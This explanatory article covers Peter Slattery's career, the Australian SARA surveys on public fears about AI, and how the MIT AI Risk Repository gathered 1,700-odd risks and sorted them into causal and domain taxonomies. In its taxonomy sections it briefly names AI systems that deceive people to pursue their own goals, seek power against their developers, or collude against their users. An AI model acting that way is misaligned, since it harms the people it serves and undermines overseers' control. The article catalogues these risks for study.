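# Peter Slattery and the MIT AI Risk Repository

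## Slattery's early work and the Australian surveys on AI risk

Peter Slattery is a research scientist at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studies the technical and economic drivers of advances in computing. He led the creation of the AI Risk Repository, a free public database of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) first published in August 2024. The Repository gathers risks that other authors have described and sorts them by cause and type of harm.

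In this field, a framework is a published document that proposes a structured list or classification of AI risks. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting those risks. If a government report lists ten dangers of AI under four headings, the report is a framework, and the headings with their definitions are its taxonomy.

Dozens of AI risk frameworks exist, and they often use one word for different things. One may use "privacy" to cover a language model leaking somebody's medical details from its training data, while another uses it to mean freedom from a state that watches its citizens with AI. Filtering the training data helps with the leak but not the surveillance, so a count of frameworks that cover "privacy" combines two separate problems. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) argued that the lack of a shared understanding makes it harder to discuss,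 research and react to AI risks. They offered a database of 777 risks as a common frame of reference.

### From information systems to MIT

Slattery studied behaviour before he worked on AI risk. He has a PhD in information systems from the University of New South Wales. According to *Peter Slattery*, his profile at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he has experience with literature reviews, interviews, experiments, surveys and structural equation modelling (a statistical technique for testing how variables relate). Before MIT, he was a research fellow at BehaviourWorks Australia, a behaviour-change research group at Monash University. There, according to Monash Lens' *Peter Slattery*, he worked on how persuasion and digital technologies can encourage socially beneficial behaviour.

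Alongside this he was active in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to try to work out how to do the most good. He helped build its groups at the University of New South Wales, in Sydney and in Ireland, ran marketing for its 2019 Australian conference, and helped develop a course on the subject at the University of Queensland. He also co-founded Ready Research, which started as a group of volunteers doing behavioural science. Slattery (2022) described it in the forum entry *Ready Research* as a provider of research, training and communication services for "the world's most pressing problems". It has a consulting team and an academic arm. The psychologist Michael Noetel leads the academic arm from the University of Queensland, and its current aims, according to Ready Research, are to help people make important decisions, to reduce existential risk and to improve global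 health.

Slattery's writing from these years is mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He founded and edited a behavioural science newsletter there; the December 2023 edition was its eleventh. His colleague Emily Grundy made the general case for behavioural science on the forum in *The Role of Behavioural Science in Effective Altruism* (2023), which explained what the discipline is, how it relates to the movement, and which mistakes people commonly make when they try to change behaviour for the good of society. Grundy later co-authored the Repository paper.

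Slattery's own longer posts are about how to organise the people who work on AI safety. In December 2022 he argued that "movement builders", who recruit and support others in a cause, should help the AI safety community optimise who contributes, what they contribute, and how they coordinate. In a March 2023 sequel he proposed an approach in terms of projects, professions and skills, and offered a bounty for feedback on it. Five days later he asked readers to check his assumptions about what the AI safety community needed, and the career plans he had based on them. By December 2023 he was advertising positions at MIT FutureTech, according to the list of posts under his forum name, PeterSlattery.

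The Repository is plausibly a product of this line of thought, since people who lack common terms for risks will struggle to divide up the work on them. Slattery has remained interested in how the field allocates its people. In a later forum comment, he agreed that effective altruism urgently needs more grantmakers. He suggested that the funder Coefficient Giving recruit strong forecasters, let newcomers start by making very small grants, and give larger budgets to those who do well. He calls his own mix of research, communication and operations "fractional movement building".

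According to his LinkedIn profile, *Peter Slattery, PhD*, Slattery began at MIT as an affiliate researcher and also writes on AI for the magazine *Psychology Today*. The Repository has since become part of a wider programme, the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Its *About Us* page lists him as engagement lead and Alexander Saeri, a social psychologist, as project director.

### The 2024 survey

Before the Repository, Ready Research's main contribution to the subject was the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), an opinion survey it designed with the University of Queensland. The survey covered what Australians feared from AI and what they wanted their government to do. The university ran it online between 18 January and 5 February 2024 with 1,141 adults from a commercial research panel. The researchers set quotas so that the sample matched the national population by gender, age group, and state or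 territory. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the survey.

Quotas alone do not make a panel representative, so the team used multilevel regression with poststratification to turn the answers into population estimates. This method first models how people of each combination of sex, age, state and education would answer, with estimates for small groups drawing partly on data from similar groups. It then averages those estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population in the 2021 census. This corrects for a sample with too many graduates, for example, but not for differences that the census does not record, such as a greater interest in technology among people who join online panels, or for the effects of question wording.

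Respondents considered 14 possible bad outcomes. They worried most about AI systems acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Other leading fears were job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. They were least worried about AI-assisted surveillance and biased decision-making.

Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, reported the main results for a general audience:

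- 80% agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 86% wanted a new government body for AI, comparable to the regulator that approves medicines in Australia.
- Two-thirds would support a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up.
- Preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" ranked first among priorities for government action.

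The article and the team's own briefing describe the 80% figure differently. The article refers to "catastrophic risks", while the briefing refers to "the risk of extinction", the wording of a well-known 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads. A person could well rank one of these beside nuclear war and not the other. The two sources also differ slightly on foreign policy. The article reports that nine in ten Australians want their country to lead international efforts on AI, while the briefing reports eight in ten.

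When respondents compared possible causes of human extinction, they thought only nuclear war and climate change were likelier than AI, and they placed pandemics and asteroids below it. About one in three thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Still, more respondents supported developing AI (four in ten) than opposed it (three in ten). About four in ten expected AI to do more good than harm, and the same share expected more harm than good.

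Noetel and his co-authors compared these answers with the Australian government's interim plan of January 2024, which proposed to strengthen the laws on privacy, online safety and disinformation and to develop voluntary safety standards. They argued that Australians wanted a more safety-focused approach that put regulation first, and suggested a dedicated regulator, independent audits of high-risk systems and liability for companies whose AI causes harm.

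Slattery's part in the survey seems to have been small. The article is by Noetel, Saeri and Jess Graham, a research officer at the University of Queensland, and the briefing lists Saeri as the contact. Noetel estimated that the survey took three people about two weeks of full-time work, which fits the three names on the article. Slattery's connection to the survey is that he co-founded one of the two organisations behind it. Noetel, Saeri and Graham later collaborated with him on the Repository paper and are among its ten listed authors.

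### Whether the survey overstated concern

When the team posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter was surprised that people feared large, abstract dangers more than well-defined ones such as bias, and that they wanted so much regulation of a technology that more of them supported than opposed. The answers looked very similar to the views of existential risk specialists, so the commenter was mildly worried that the survey had led people "to express more concern than they feel".

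Noetel, replying for the team, was less surprised. Members of the public had also given high figures in an earlier forecasting tournament, about 5% for AI, and he thought that most people, himself included, are bad at telling apart probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. He tentatively suggested that people want both the technology and strict rules because they like technology but want government to keep them safe. Australians support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons, which he did not think was necessarily contradictory. He said he did not know whether the answers would have changed if the questions had made the downsides of caution more vivid, and he asked for suggestions.

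That admission leaves much of the objection unanswered. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that preventing a catastrophe should be a priority, and a list of 14 possible harms will bring to mind some they had never considered. But a questionnaire that simply frightened people should also have lowered support for AI, and more respondents supported AI than opposed it.

Polls by other organisations help show which of SARA's findings are reliable. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reported a text-message poll of 3,543 adults, in which 25% saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. The question and time span differ from SARA's, but the result is close to SARA's figure of a third, and the Roy Morgan poll had no connection to effective altruism funding. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians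 believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported a survey by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which 65% of respondents said in November 2026 that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up from 52% in 2024.

SARA's ranking of fears has less support. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, the top three concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. Jobs and misuse also ranked high in SARA, but misaligned systems, which SARA's respondents ranked first, were not in the campaign's top three. SARA's respondents also ranked surveillance near the bottom, despite the campaign's finding on privacy. Part of this difference may arise because "privacy" is ambiguous, since a person can be fairly relaxed about AI-assisted surveillance and still hate the idea of a chatbot company keeping their messages. Several independent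 polls support the claim that Australians worry about AI and want it regulated, but the claim that they fear misaligned systems most depends largely on how SARA described the options.

### The 2025 survey and the "4,000 times" figure

The second SARA survey covered 933 Australians, and its technical report is dated 26 November 2025. Noetel (2026) presented the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. He is the article's only listed author, and it mentions neither Slattery nor Ready Research.

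The survey's leading result is that 94% of respondents expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Only 23% trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When asked what stops people from using AI, 57% chose privacy concerns and 32% chose distrust of the companies that make it. When they had to choose between two worries, 74% chose too little government regulation and 26% chose too much.

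This time the survey included questions about trade-offs, which Noetel had been unsure about in 2024. Eighty per cent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept a delay of fifty years. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and twenty more years of life. These answers partly address the objection that respondents could agree without giving anything up, but they also support it. Respondents were nearly unanimous on the aviation question, but only about half refused the risk when it came with a large, concrete benefit. The delay question also supplied the 5% starting risk, which respondents may not have believed in beforehand.

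Noetel used the aviation result to argue that there is a gap between public expectations and expert forecasts. He wrote that commercial flight carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. He concluded from these figures that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. He compared the lower figure to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeated both multiples.

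The article does not show the steps between the forecasts and the multiples, but it is possible to work backwards. The aviation figures are worldwide totals: 150 deaths at 1 in 30 million implies 4.5 billion passenger journeys, about what the world's airlines carry in a year. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year. That is some 1,640 a day, or five aircraft with about 330 people in each, so the Dreamliners come from the same sum. Over the 75 years to 2100 it makes 45 million deaths. This is an expected value, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With a probability of 2%, the catastrophe would have to kill 2.25 billion people on average. The same steps for the higher multiple, on the assumption that it belongs with the 12% forecast, give a similar toll:

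| Multiple of aviation | Deaths a year | Deaths by 2100 | Chance of catastrophe | Implied deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 600,000 | 45 million | 2% | 2.25 billion |
| 30,000 | 4.5 million | 338 million | 12% | 2.8 billion |

The two tolls are close enough to suggest that the calculation went roughly this way. An average between two and three billion would make sense if some of the imagined catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed far fewer.

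The comparison is questionable because it sets recorded aviation deaths against a forecast of an unprecedented event, with the expected deaths spread evenly over 75 years. Noetel wrote that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, which goes further than the forecasts do, because a 2% chance by 2100 may lie almost entirely in later decades. The number of Dreamliners also represents worldwide deaths. Australia's share by population would be about 2,000 deaths a year, or six aircraft.

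The larger difficulty is comparing the survey with the forecast. Someone who says AI systems should be as safe as airliners may be thinking of a medical chatbot or a self-driving car, and may mean that the product should very rarely kill its user. The forecasters were estimating the chance of a disaster for civilisation. The 94% and the 4,000 come from different questions, so the "gap" between them is partly a result of comparing them.

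The precise multiple is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that the forecast risk is far above that of flying is more reliable. Even if the catastrophe killed only 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, a 2% chance of it by 2100 would mean some 21,000 expected deaths a year, about 140 times the toll of aviation. A catastrophe on this scale would also damage the rest of the world, unlike a plane crash, and people do not choose to be exposed to it as they do when they buy a plane ticket. Rejecting the comparison altogether requires rejecting the forecasts, which people who know the field well do disagree about.

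### Consultations and the campaign for AI safety

The surveys were soon used as evidence in Australian politics, mostly by people other than Slattery. The government's 2023 consultation, Safe and Responsible AI, drew more than 500 submissions. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, a forum post from July that year, publicised an open letter and workshops to help people write submissions. The contacts were Greg Sadler and Saeri, both with addresses at Good Ancestors, a policy charity that coordinates the campaign Australians for AI Safety.

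Slattery did make a submission to the next large consultation, a Senate committee inquiry into the adoption of AI set up in March 2024. The committee's final report lists 245 submissions, including number 18 from Dr Peter Slattery and number 48 from Ready Research (Australian Senate, 2024). Australians for AI Safety and Good Ancestors Policy also made submissions. Sadler gave evidence in person on 16 August 2024 as head of Good Ancestors and coordinator of the campaign, and called for an AI safety institute modelled on Britain's. Neither Slattery nor anyone from Ready Research testified.

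Good Ancestors used the survey to support its case. The charity's page on its submission, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, lists a representative survey of Australian adults' perceptions of AI risk among its key resources. A press release distributed by Medianet (2024) that August called for a safety institute and credited the 80% figure to the University of Queensland. It also quoted Soroush Pour, head of the company Harmony Intelligence and a co-author of Slattery's on the Repository paper published the same month. Before the 2025 federal election, the campaign rated the parties on whether they backed a safety institute and an AI act. The release announcing the ratings, Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quoted Saeri in support of stronger safeguards.

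Slattery made a submission to the same inquiry as the campaign and shared several colleagues with it, but none of these documents shows him having a role in the campaign. Saeri, by contrast, helped to write the 2024 survey and was also a contact for the people who lobbied on the issue. His dual role is a reason to look closely at the survey's choice of questions and to put more trust in the results that Roy Morgan and the Lowy Institute also found, though it does not alter the sampling or the census weighting.

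## How the 2024 Repository was built and how it classifies risks

Slattery had a much larger role in the Repository than in the Australian surveys. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, names him as project lead, and he is the first author and contact for the August 2024 paper. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, is the last of its ten authors, a position many fields give to the senior researcher.

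A later version of the paper states who did what. Slattery, Saeri, Grundy and Noetel conceived the study with Thompson. Those four and Graham, half of the authors, came from Ready Research or the University of Queensland, the organisations behind the 2024 survey. Slattery also worked on the methods, data collection, analysis and first draft. Thompson helped to supervise the work and ran the project's administration with Saeri and Noetel. The other four authors also had supervisory roles: Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk; Stephen Casper of MIT's computer science laboratory; and James Dao and Soroush Pour of Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks.

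### Finding the frameworks

In April 2024 the team registered a public plan for the review on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers archive plans and data. Slattery and colleagues wanted documents that mainly aimed to propose a new framework of AI risks and that covered more than one place and industry. They defined "AI risk" as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. They excluded theses, book chapters, editorials, anything not in English, and documents that only discussed someone else's framework. After registering the plan, they also excluded documents on a single category of risk, such as unfair decisions, and documents on abstract sources of risk or on how to carry out a risk assessment.

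On 4 April they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. A record had to match all three parts of the search in its title, abstract or keywords:

- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- "framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

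Searching for such common words returned 17,288 records. To avoid reading them all, two team members used ASReview, a program that learns from a reviewer's decisions. Each time the reviewer marks a record as relevant or irrelevant, the program re-ranks the unread records and shows the top one next. The two screeners practised on 23 records and agreed on 21 of them. They then labelled 264 random records to train the program, and each worked through the ranked records independently.

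With a program like this, relevant records become rarer as the screening goes on, but there is no point at which they have certainly run out. The team therefore took four stopping conditions from a published procedure that aims to find 95% of the relevant records:

- The reviewers have marked every key paper as relevant.
- They have screened at least twice as many records as they expect to be relevant.
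- They have screened more than 10% of the records, which here meant over 1,700.
- The last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

The screening met every condition except the one on key papers, because only three of the team's four had come up. The fourth was several thousand places further down the ranking, which Slattery and colleagues attributed to a bug in the model. The model could also have ranked relevant papers that the team didn't know about too low to be found.

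They therefore switched from a simple classifier to a neural network. The classifier had classified records by which words they contained and how rare those words were, while the neural network used a numerical representation of what the sentences mean. The missing paper was among the first two records it brought up. The screeners continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. As a final check, they went back through records they had already rejected, using the same 50-record rule.

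This left 91 documents to read in full. One team member read them all, and a second reading of a tenth of them produced no disagreements. The team then checked the references of each included document and the later papers that cited it. It also sent its provisional list to those documents' authors and to other experts, and asked what was missing.

The final set had 43 documents. According to the paper's list, 21 came from the keyword search of databases, 13 from the citation search and 9 from the experts, so the keyword search alone would have missed about half of them. It missed the framework that the team later used as the basis for its Causal Taxonomy, possibly because that framework's title has the word "dangerous" where others have "risk", and "dangerous" was not a search term.

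### From 43 documents to 777 risk entries

Five authors copied the risks into a spreadsheet. For each risk, they recorded the page number and the names and descriptions of its category and any subcategory. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy noted that the database also links each risk to its source's title and authors, so users can check the context.

The team extracted each risk as its authors had presented it, without rewording it or guessing at what they meant. This rule came from grounded theory, a qualitative research tradition in which researchers try to draw categories from the data rather than impose them. The team extracted 777 risk entries this way.

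The same rule leaves duplicates in the database. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published related frameworks in 2021, 2022 and 2023. All three are among the 43 documents and cover leaks of private information, so this risk has several entries from one group alone. Merging them would have meant judging that two descriptions mean the same thing, and the team was trying to avoid that kind of interpretation at this stage. The 777 entries therefore describe fewer than 777 distinct risks, and the paper does not estimate how many.

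### Why there are two taxonomies

The team had planned to produce a single classification, but found that the existing frameworks were of two kinds that could not be combined. Some covered causes, meaning how, when or why an AI system becomes a danger. Others covered hazards and harms, such as discrimination or cyberattacks, with little detail on how these arise.

As examples of the mismatch, Slattery and colleagues give "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", a category in a causal framework, and "misuse", a category in a framework of harms. A mistake in development can lead to almost any harm, and most harms can come about in several ways, so many risks would fit equally well in two places on a list that combined both kinds of category.

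The team therefore built a Causal Taxonomy and a Domain Taxonomy, and classified the entries under each. Users can filter the database by either or both. Someone interested in discrimination and toxicity, for example, can separate sources that describe developers training a model on toxic text before release from sources that describe a released model showing toxic text to its users.

The team built each taxonomy using best-fit framework synthesis, a review method in which researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and try to sort their data into it. They look for themes in the data that do not fit, then add, redefine or rearrange categories and sort again. They repeat this until the framework can accommodate all the relevant data.

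Starting from an existing framework is quicker than inventing categories from scratch, but the choice of framework affects all the later work, because later changes only revise it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledged that this could distort sources with a different outlook. To guard against this, they sorted each entry by its exact wording, which limits misreadings of single entries but does not remove the influence of the starting categories.

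### The Causal Taxonomy

The starting point for the Repository's causal taxonomy was *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The team chose it because it was simple, comprehensive and much cited, and defined its categories well enough for others to use.

Yampolskiy sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight "pathways" by combining two timings with four causes. The system can become dangerous before or after deployment, either because somebody made it dangerous on purpose, because somebody did so by mistake, because of its environment, or independently, for instance by repeatedly improving itself.

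The four causes mix up who is responsible with whether they meant it. The team's first step was to separate these, as follows:

| Yampolskiy's cause | Source of the danger | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | External | Intentional |
| By mistake | External | Unintentional |
| Environment | External | Environmental |
| Independently | Internal | Unintentional |

No row in the original scheme combines an internal source with intent, so there is no obvious place for an AI system that deceives people to achieve its own goal. Many of the frameworks in the review discuss such systems. Once source and intent were separate questions, coders could record any combination of answers.

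Three authors then tried the scheme on a sample of entries and found several problems. "Cause" was too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be parts of a cause, so they replaced it with "actor", meaning a human or an AI system. "Unclear" was easy to confuse with "unintentional". The "environmental" label was supposed to describe intent but only meant that nobody had acted, so they moved it under "actor". They also wanted a label for ambiguous entries and, because one paper mentioned aliens, another for risks from a third party.

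After a further trial, two coders reduced each factor to two main levels and an "Other", because nearly all clearly worded risks fitted one of the main levels. Four experts and potential users then reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" blurs the line between an agent and a tool, since a gun is involved in a shooting but is not an actor. The team changed the word to "entity". Another suggestion was to record each risk's severity and probability, which the team left for future work.

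The final taxonomy has three factors with three levels each:

| Factor | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | A developer chooses poor training data |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | A model generates harmful content |
| Entity | Other | Something else causes it, or the source is ambiguous | Weak points in development software threaten the finished model |
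| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Somebody programs a system to deceive |
| Intent | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | Incomplete data make a system biased |
| Intent | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | A system may infringe privacy through the data it collects |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | Coding errors leave a model vulnerable |
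| Timing | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | Somebody uses AI to make a bioweapon |
| Timing | Other | The source gives no clear time | A source asks for resilience to attack without saying when |

Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to begin when end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

Each entry gets exactly one level for each factor. "Other" is used when the cause is of a third kind, the source is vague, or the risk belongs to both main levels. For example, generative models use large amounts of electricity and water in training and in use, so an entry describing this gets "Other" for timing even if the source is clear. A high share of "Other" therefore does not directly measure how vaguely people write about AI risk.

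The levels also describe how a source presents a risk, which may differ from how the risk comes about. For example, two authors may be describing the same hiring system. If one writes that biased models will treat job applicants unfairly, the coder records an AI entity, but if the other writes that careless developers will build biased models, the coder records a human one.

### The Domain Taxonomy

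For hazards and harms, the team began with *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022) by Weidinger and colleagues. It was among the most cited frameworks in the review, its categories were common in other frameworks, and its authors had revised it over several publications. It covered six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

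Saeri did most of the sorting, applying the framework to 100 entries and discussing the results with Slattery. The entries that most often didn't fit were about AI systems that fail or pursue the wrong goals, attacks on AI systems, competition between developers, and failures of governance. Weidinger and colleagues had written about the harms of language models, so they had little reason to include malfunctioning weapons or races between states. The team added a seventh area for the safety and limitations of AI systems, and new subcategories elsewhere for security, competition and governance.

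Saeri then sorted another 100 entries and rechecked the earlier ones. At this stage the team reworded labels that only made sense for systems that produce text. It also added the welfare and rights of AI systems, arguing that "safety" could include keeping AI systems safe from humans. The team grouped lethal autonomous weapons, which had briefly had their own subcategory in the new area, with cyberattacks and other weapons because it thought most of the risk came from the people who control them.

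Finally, Saeri sorted the remaining 577 entries and showed the taxonomy to all the co-authors. They split one subcategory in two, to separate what an AI system does from what it is able to do. Graham wrote detailed descriptions of the subcategories from the entries that Saeri had put in them. The 2024 taxonomy had seven domains and 23 subdomains, and the team later added one more, on risks from several AI systems interacting:

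| Domain | Subdomains (in brief) |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 worse performance for some groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 loss of privacy; 2.2 security weaknesses and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 loss of a shared reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud and manipulation of chosen targets |
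| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 too much trust in AI, or unsafe use of it; 5.2 people losing control over decisions |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6.1 concentrated power and benefits; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 devalued human work and creativity; 6.4 races between developers or states; 6.5 inadequate regulation and oversight; 6.6 damage to the environment |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI goals in conflict with human ones; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 weak or unreliable performance; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks (added after 2024) |

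Some neighbouring subdomains are easy to confuse. Subdomain 5.1 covers people who trust or depend on an AI system more than they should, such as someone in a mental health crisis who turns to a chatbot for therapy. Subdomain 5.2 covers people or organisations that hand over decisions until they lose control of them or the ability to make them. In domain 7, a system that seeks power against its developers' wishes belongs in 7.1. The skills that would make it dangerous, such as persuasion or hacking, belong in 7.2. These skills can also do harm when a malicious user directs an obedient system. A system that is not good enough for its job belongs in 7.3.

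### Two examples

Slattery and colleagues explain Yampolskiy's scheme with the example of someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain, which falls under "on purpose" and "post-deployment". In the Causal Taxonomy, the entity is human because a person decided to write the fake news. The intent is intentional because that person expected the false stories. The timing is post-deployment because the model was already in use.

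The domain is harder to choose. The output is false information, which suggests domain 3, but somebody is misusing a tool, which suggests domain 4. Slattery and colleagues accept that the domains overlap and that AI-generated disinformation is relevant to both. In such cases, the coder picks the single most relevant category. Subdomain 3.1 covers false information that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, while 4.1 covers deliberate campaigns to influence politics and opinion, so the fake news goes in 4.1. Weidinger and colleagues had made the same distinction, using "misinformation" only for cases in which the user has no malicious intent.

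The rule gives every entry one place, which prevents double counting within the taxonomy. But a user who filters the database for "Misinformation" will not see the entries on political disinformation, which many people would expect to find there. In the Causal Taxonomy, by contrast, a risk that fits two levels of a factor goes to "Other". If the Domain Taxonomy did the same, many of the AI risks people fear most could end up in a miscellaneous category.

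Suppose a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine by mistake. The AI system produced the error, so the entity is AI. The error was not an expected outcome of anybody's goal, so the intent is unintentional. The patient was using a released product, so the timing is post-deployment. The domain is 3.1, false or misleading information.

Small changes in how a source describes this case would change its classification. If the author blames developers who trained the model on unreliable medical websites, the entity becomes human, and the timing may become pre-deployment. If the author's main concern is that patients trust chatbots too much, the entry fits 5.1 better. If the author writes only that models output falsehoods, the coder cannot tell whether anybody intended them, and intent becomes "Other". Descriptions of that last kind are common. In a later version of the database, coders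 attributed 87% of the entries in 3.1 to AI but marked only 58% as unintentional and most of the rest as "Other".

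## Growth, use and criticism of the Repository, 2024 to 2026

When the Repository came out in August 2024, Slattery argued in interviews that incomplete lists of AI risks mislead the people who rely on them. In the launch release from CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, he worried that decision-makers who unwittingly used such lists would "develop collective blind spots". The TechCrunch article *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024) quoted his figures, which showed that the average framework covered 34% of the Repository's 23 subdomains, nearly a quarter covered less than 20%, and the broadest covered 70%. He told Forbes, in remarks that MIT News excerpted, that people who wrongly think they share a complete picture may waste resources and leave gaps in their mitigation plans.

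In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery said the project was meant to give newcomers an overview, show people in policy and practice where their work overlaps, and help his own team study how organisations respond to AI risks. He had expected the frameworks to have more in common than they did. He also expected most audiences to have to modify the Repository before it was useful to them.

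The 34% figure supports Slattery's argument less than it seems to. The team made the subdomains by pooling the risks from all 43 frameworks, so each framework's score compares it with everything that any of them mentioned, and low scores are partly a result of this method. Many frameworks are also narrow on purpose, and somebody who reads one on language models to learn about language models has not developed a blind spot. Slattery's worry applies to readers who mistake one such document for a complete list, and the figures don't measure how many readers do this.

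### Four versions in sixteen months

The team promised to keep the database up to date. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history, from which it is possible to work out the average size of each addition:

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Entries added | Entries per framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
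| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

These additions sum to about 1,870, which is more than the published totals. Slattery and colleagues counted 1,612 entries from 65 documents in the March 2025 version of their paper, and 1,725 from 74 in the version that the journal *Patterns* published in March 2026. The announcements probably rounded up, or the team later removed some entries. Either way, the nine frameworks in Version 3 supplied about a third of the database.

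The team has not described a repeat of its April 2024 database search. It now finds new frameworks through a public form, researchers who wrote earlier frameworks, and other experts. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it received 44 recommendations and accepted 22. From then until December 2025 it received 78 and accepted 9. Additions therefore depend on what people recommend, whereas the original set came largely from a systematic search. *Repository Updates* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2024) described plans for quarterly updates through 2025, but the team released two that year and now describes its review cycle as twice-yearly.

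The spring 2025 version introduced the 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks. The team's description of it relies heavily on one of the nine frameworks added in that version, which is entirely about AI systems that interact with each other. The subdomain covers systems that fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude against their users' interests. In one experiment, driving models that had learned American and Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear a path. Neither subdomain 7.1 (goals in conflict with human ones) nor 7.3 (weak performance) fits this failure well, because no single model pursued a bad goal or drove badly by its own conventions.

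### What the 2026 entries contain

About a third of the database's entries describe either people deliberately using a released system to cause harm (18%) or a released system causing harm that nobody intended (14%). Sources attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They place 62% after deployment and 13% before it, with the remainder under "Other".

The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, almost the same proportion as in 2024. The broadest now covers 20. Only 7% of documents mention multi-agent risks, and only two documents (3%) mention AI welfare. Those two seem to have supplied three entries in total, since every causal share reported for the AI welfare subdomain is a third or two-thirds.

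The causal shares have changed since the launch:

| Causal level | August 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI entity | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| Human entity | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Post-deployment | 65% | 62% | 62% |

Assuming the team did not change its older codings, about 35% of the entries added since the launch are coded as caused by AI and 41% as caused by humans, the reverse of the original order. The change in the sample is a better explanation for this than a shift among researchers toward blaming people. Eight of the 31 added documents date from 2023 or earlier, one of them from 2018, so the additions do not represent a later period. The shift was also complete by March 2025, after the update in which nine documents contributed several hundred entries. One of those nine, on the misuse of generative AI, contains only intentional risks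 caused by humans. The team has not published a fair test for a trend, which would sort the documents by publication year and give each the same weight.

### Who uses the Repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website users and 360 citations, including in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a testimonial on the Initiative's website, Bengio calls the Repository "a valuable database". The Repository in turn draws entries from reports that Bengio led.

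Two testimonials on the Repository's website describe specific uses, though projects select testimonials that flatter them. Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, says the Repository gave the company a starting point for its own risk taxonomy. Credo AI's resulting controls framework links more than 80 risk scenarios to over 100 regulations and over 100 governance controls. It has far fewer scenarios than the Repository's 1,600 entries, which fits Slattery's expectation that users would have to adapt the material. Madhu Srikumar of Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, says the Repository lets her organisation map real incidents to a common framework and track patterns.

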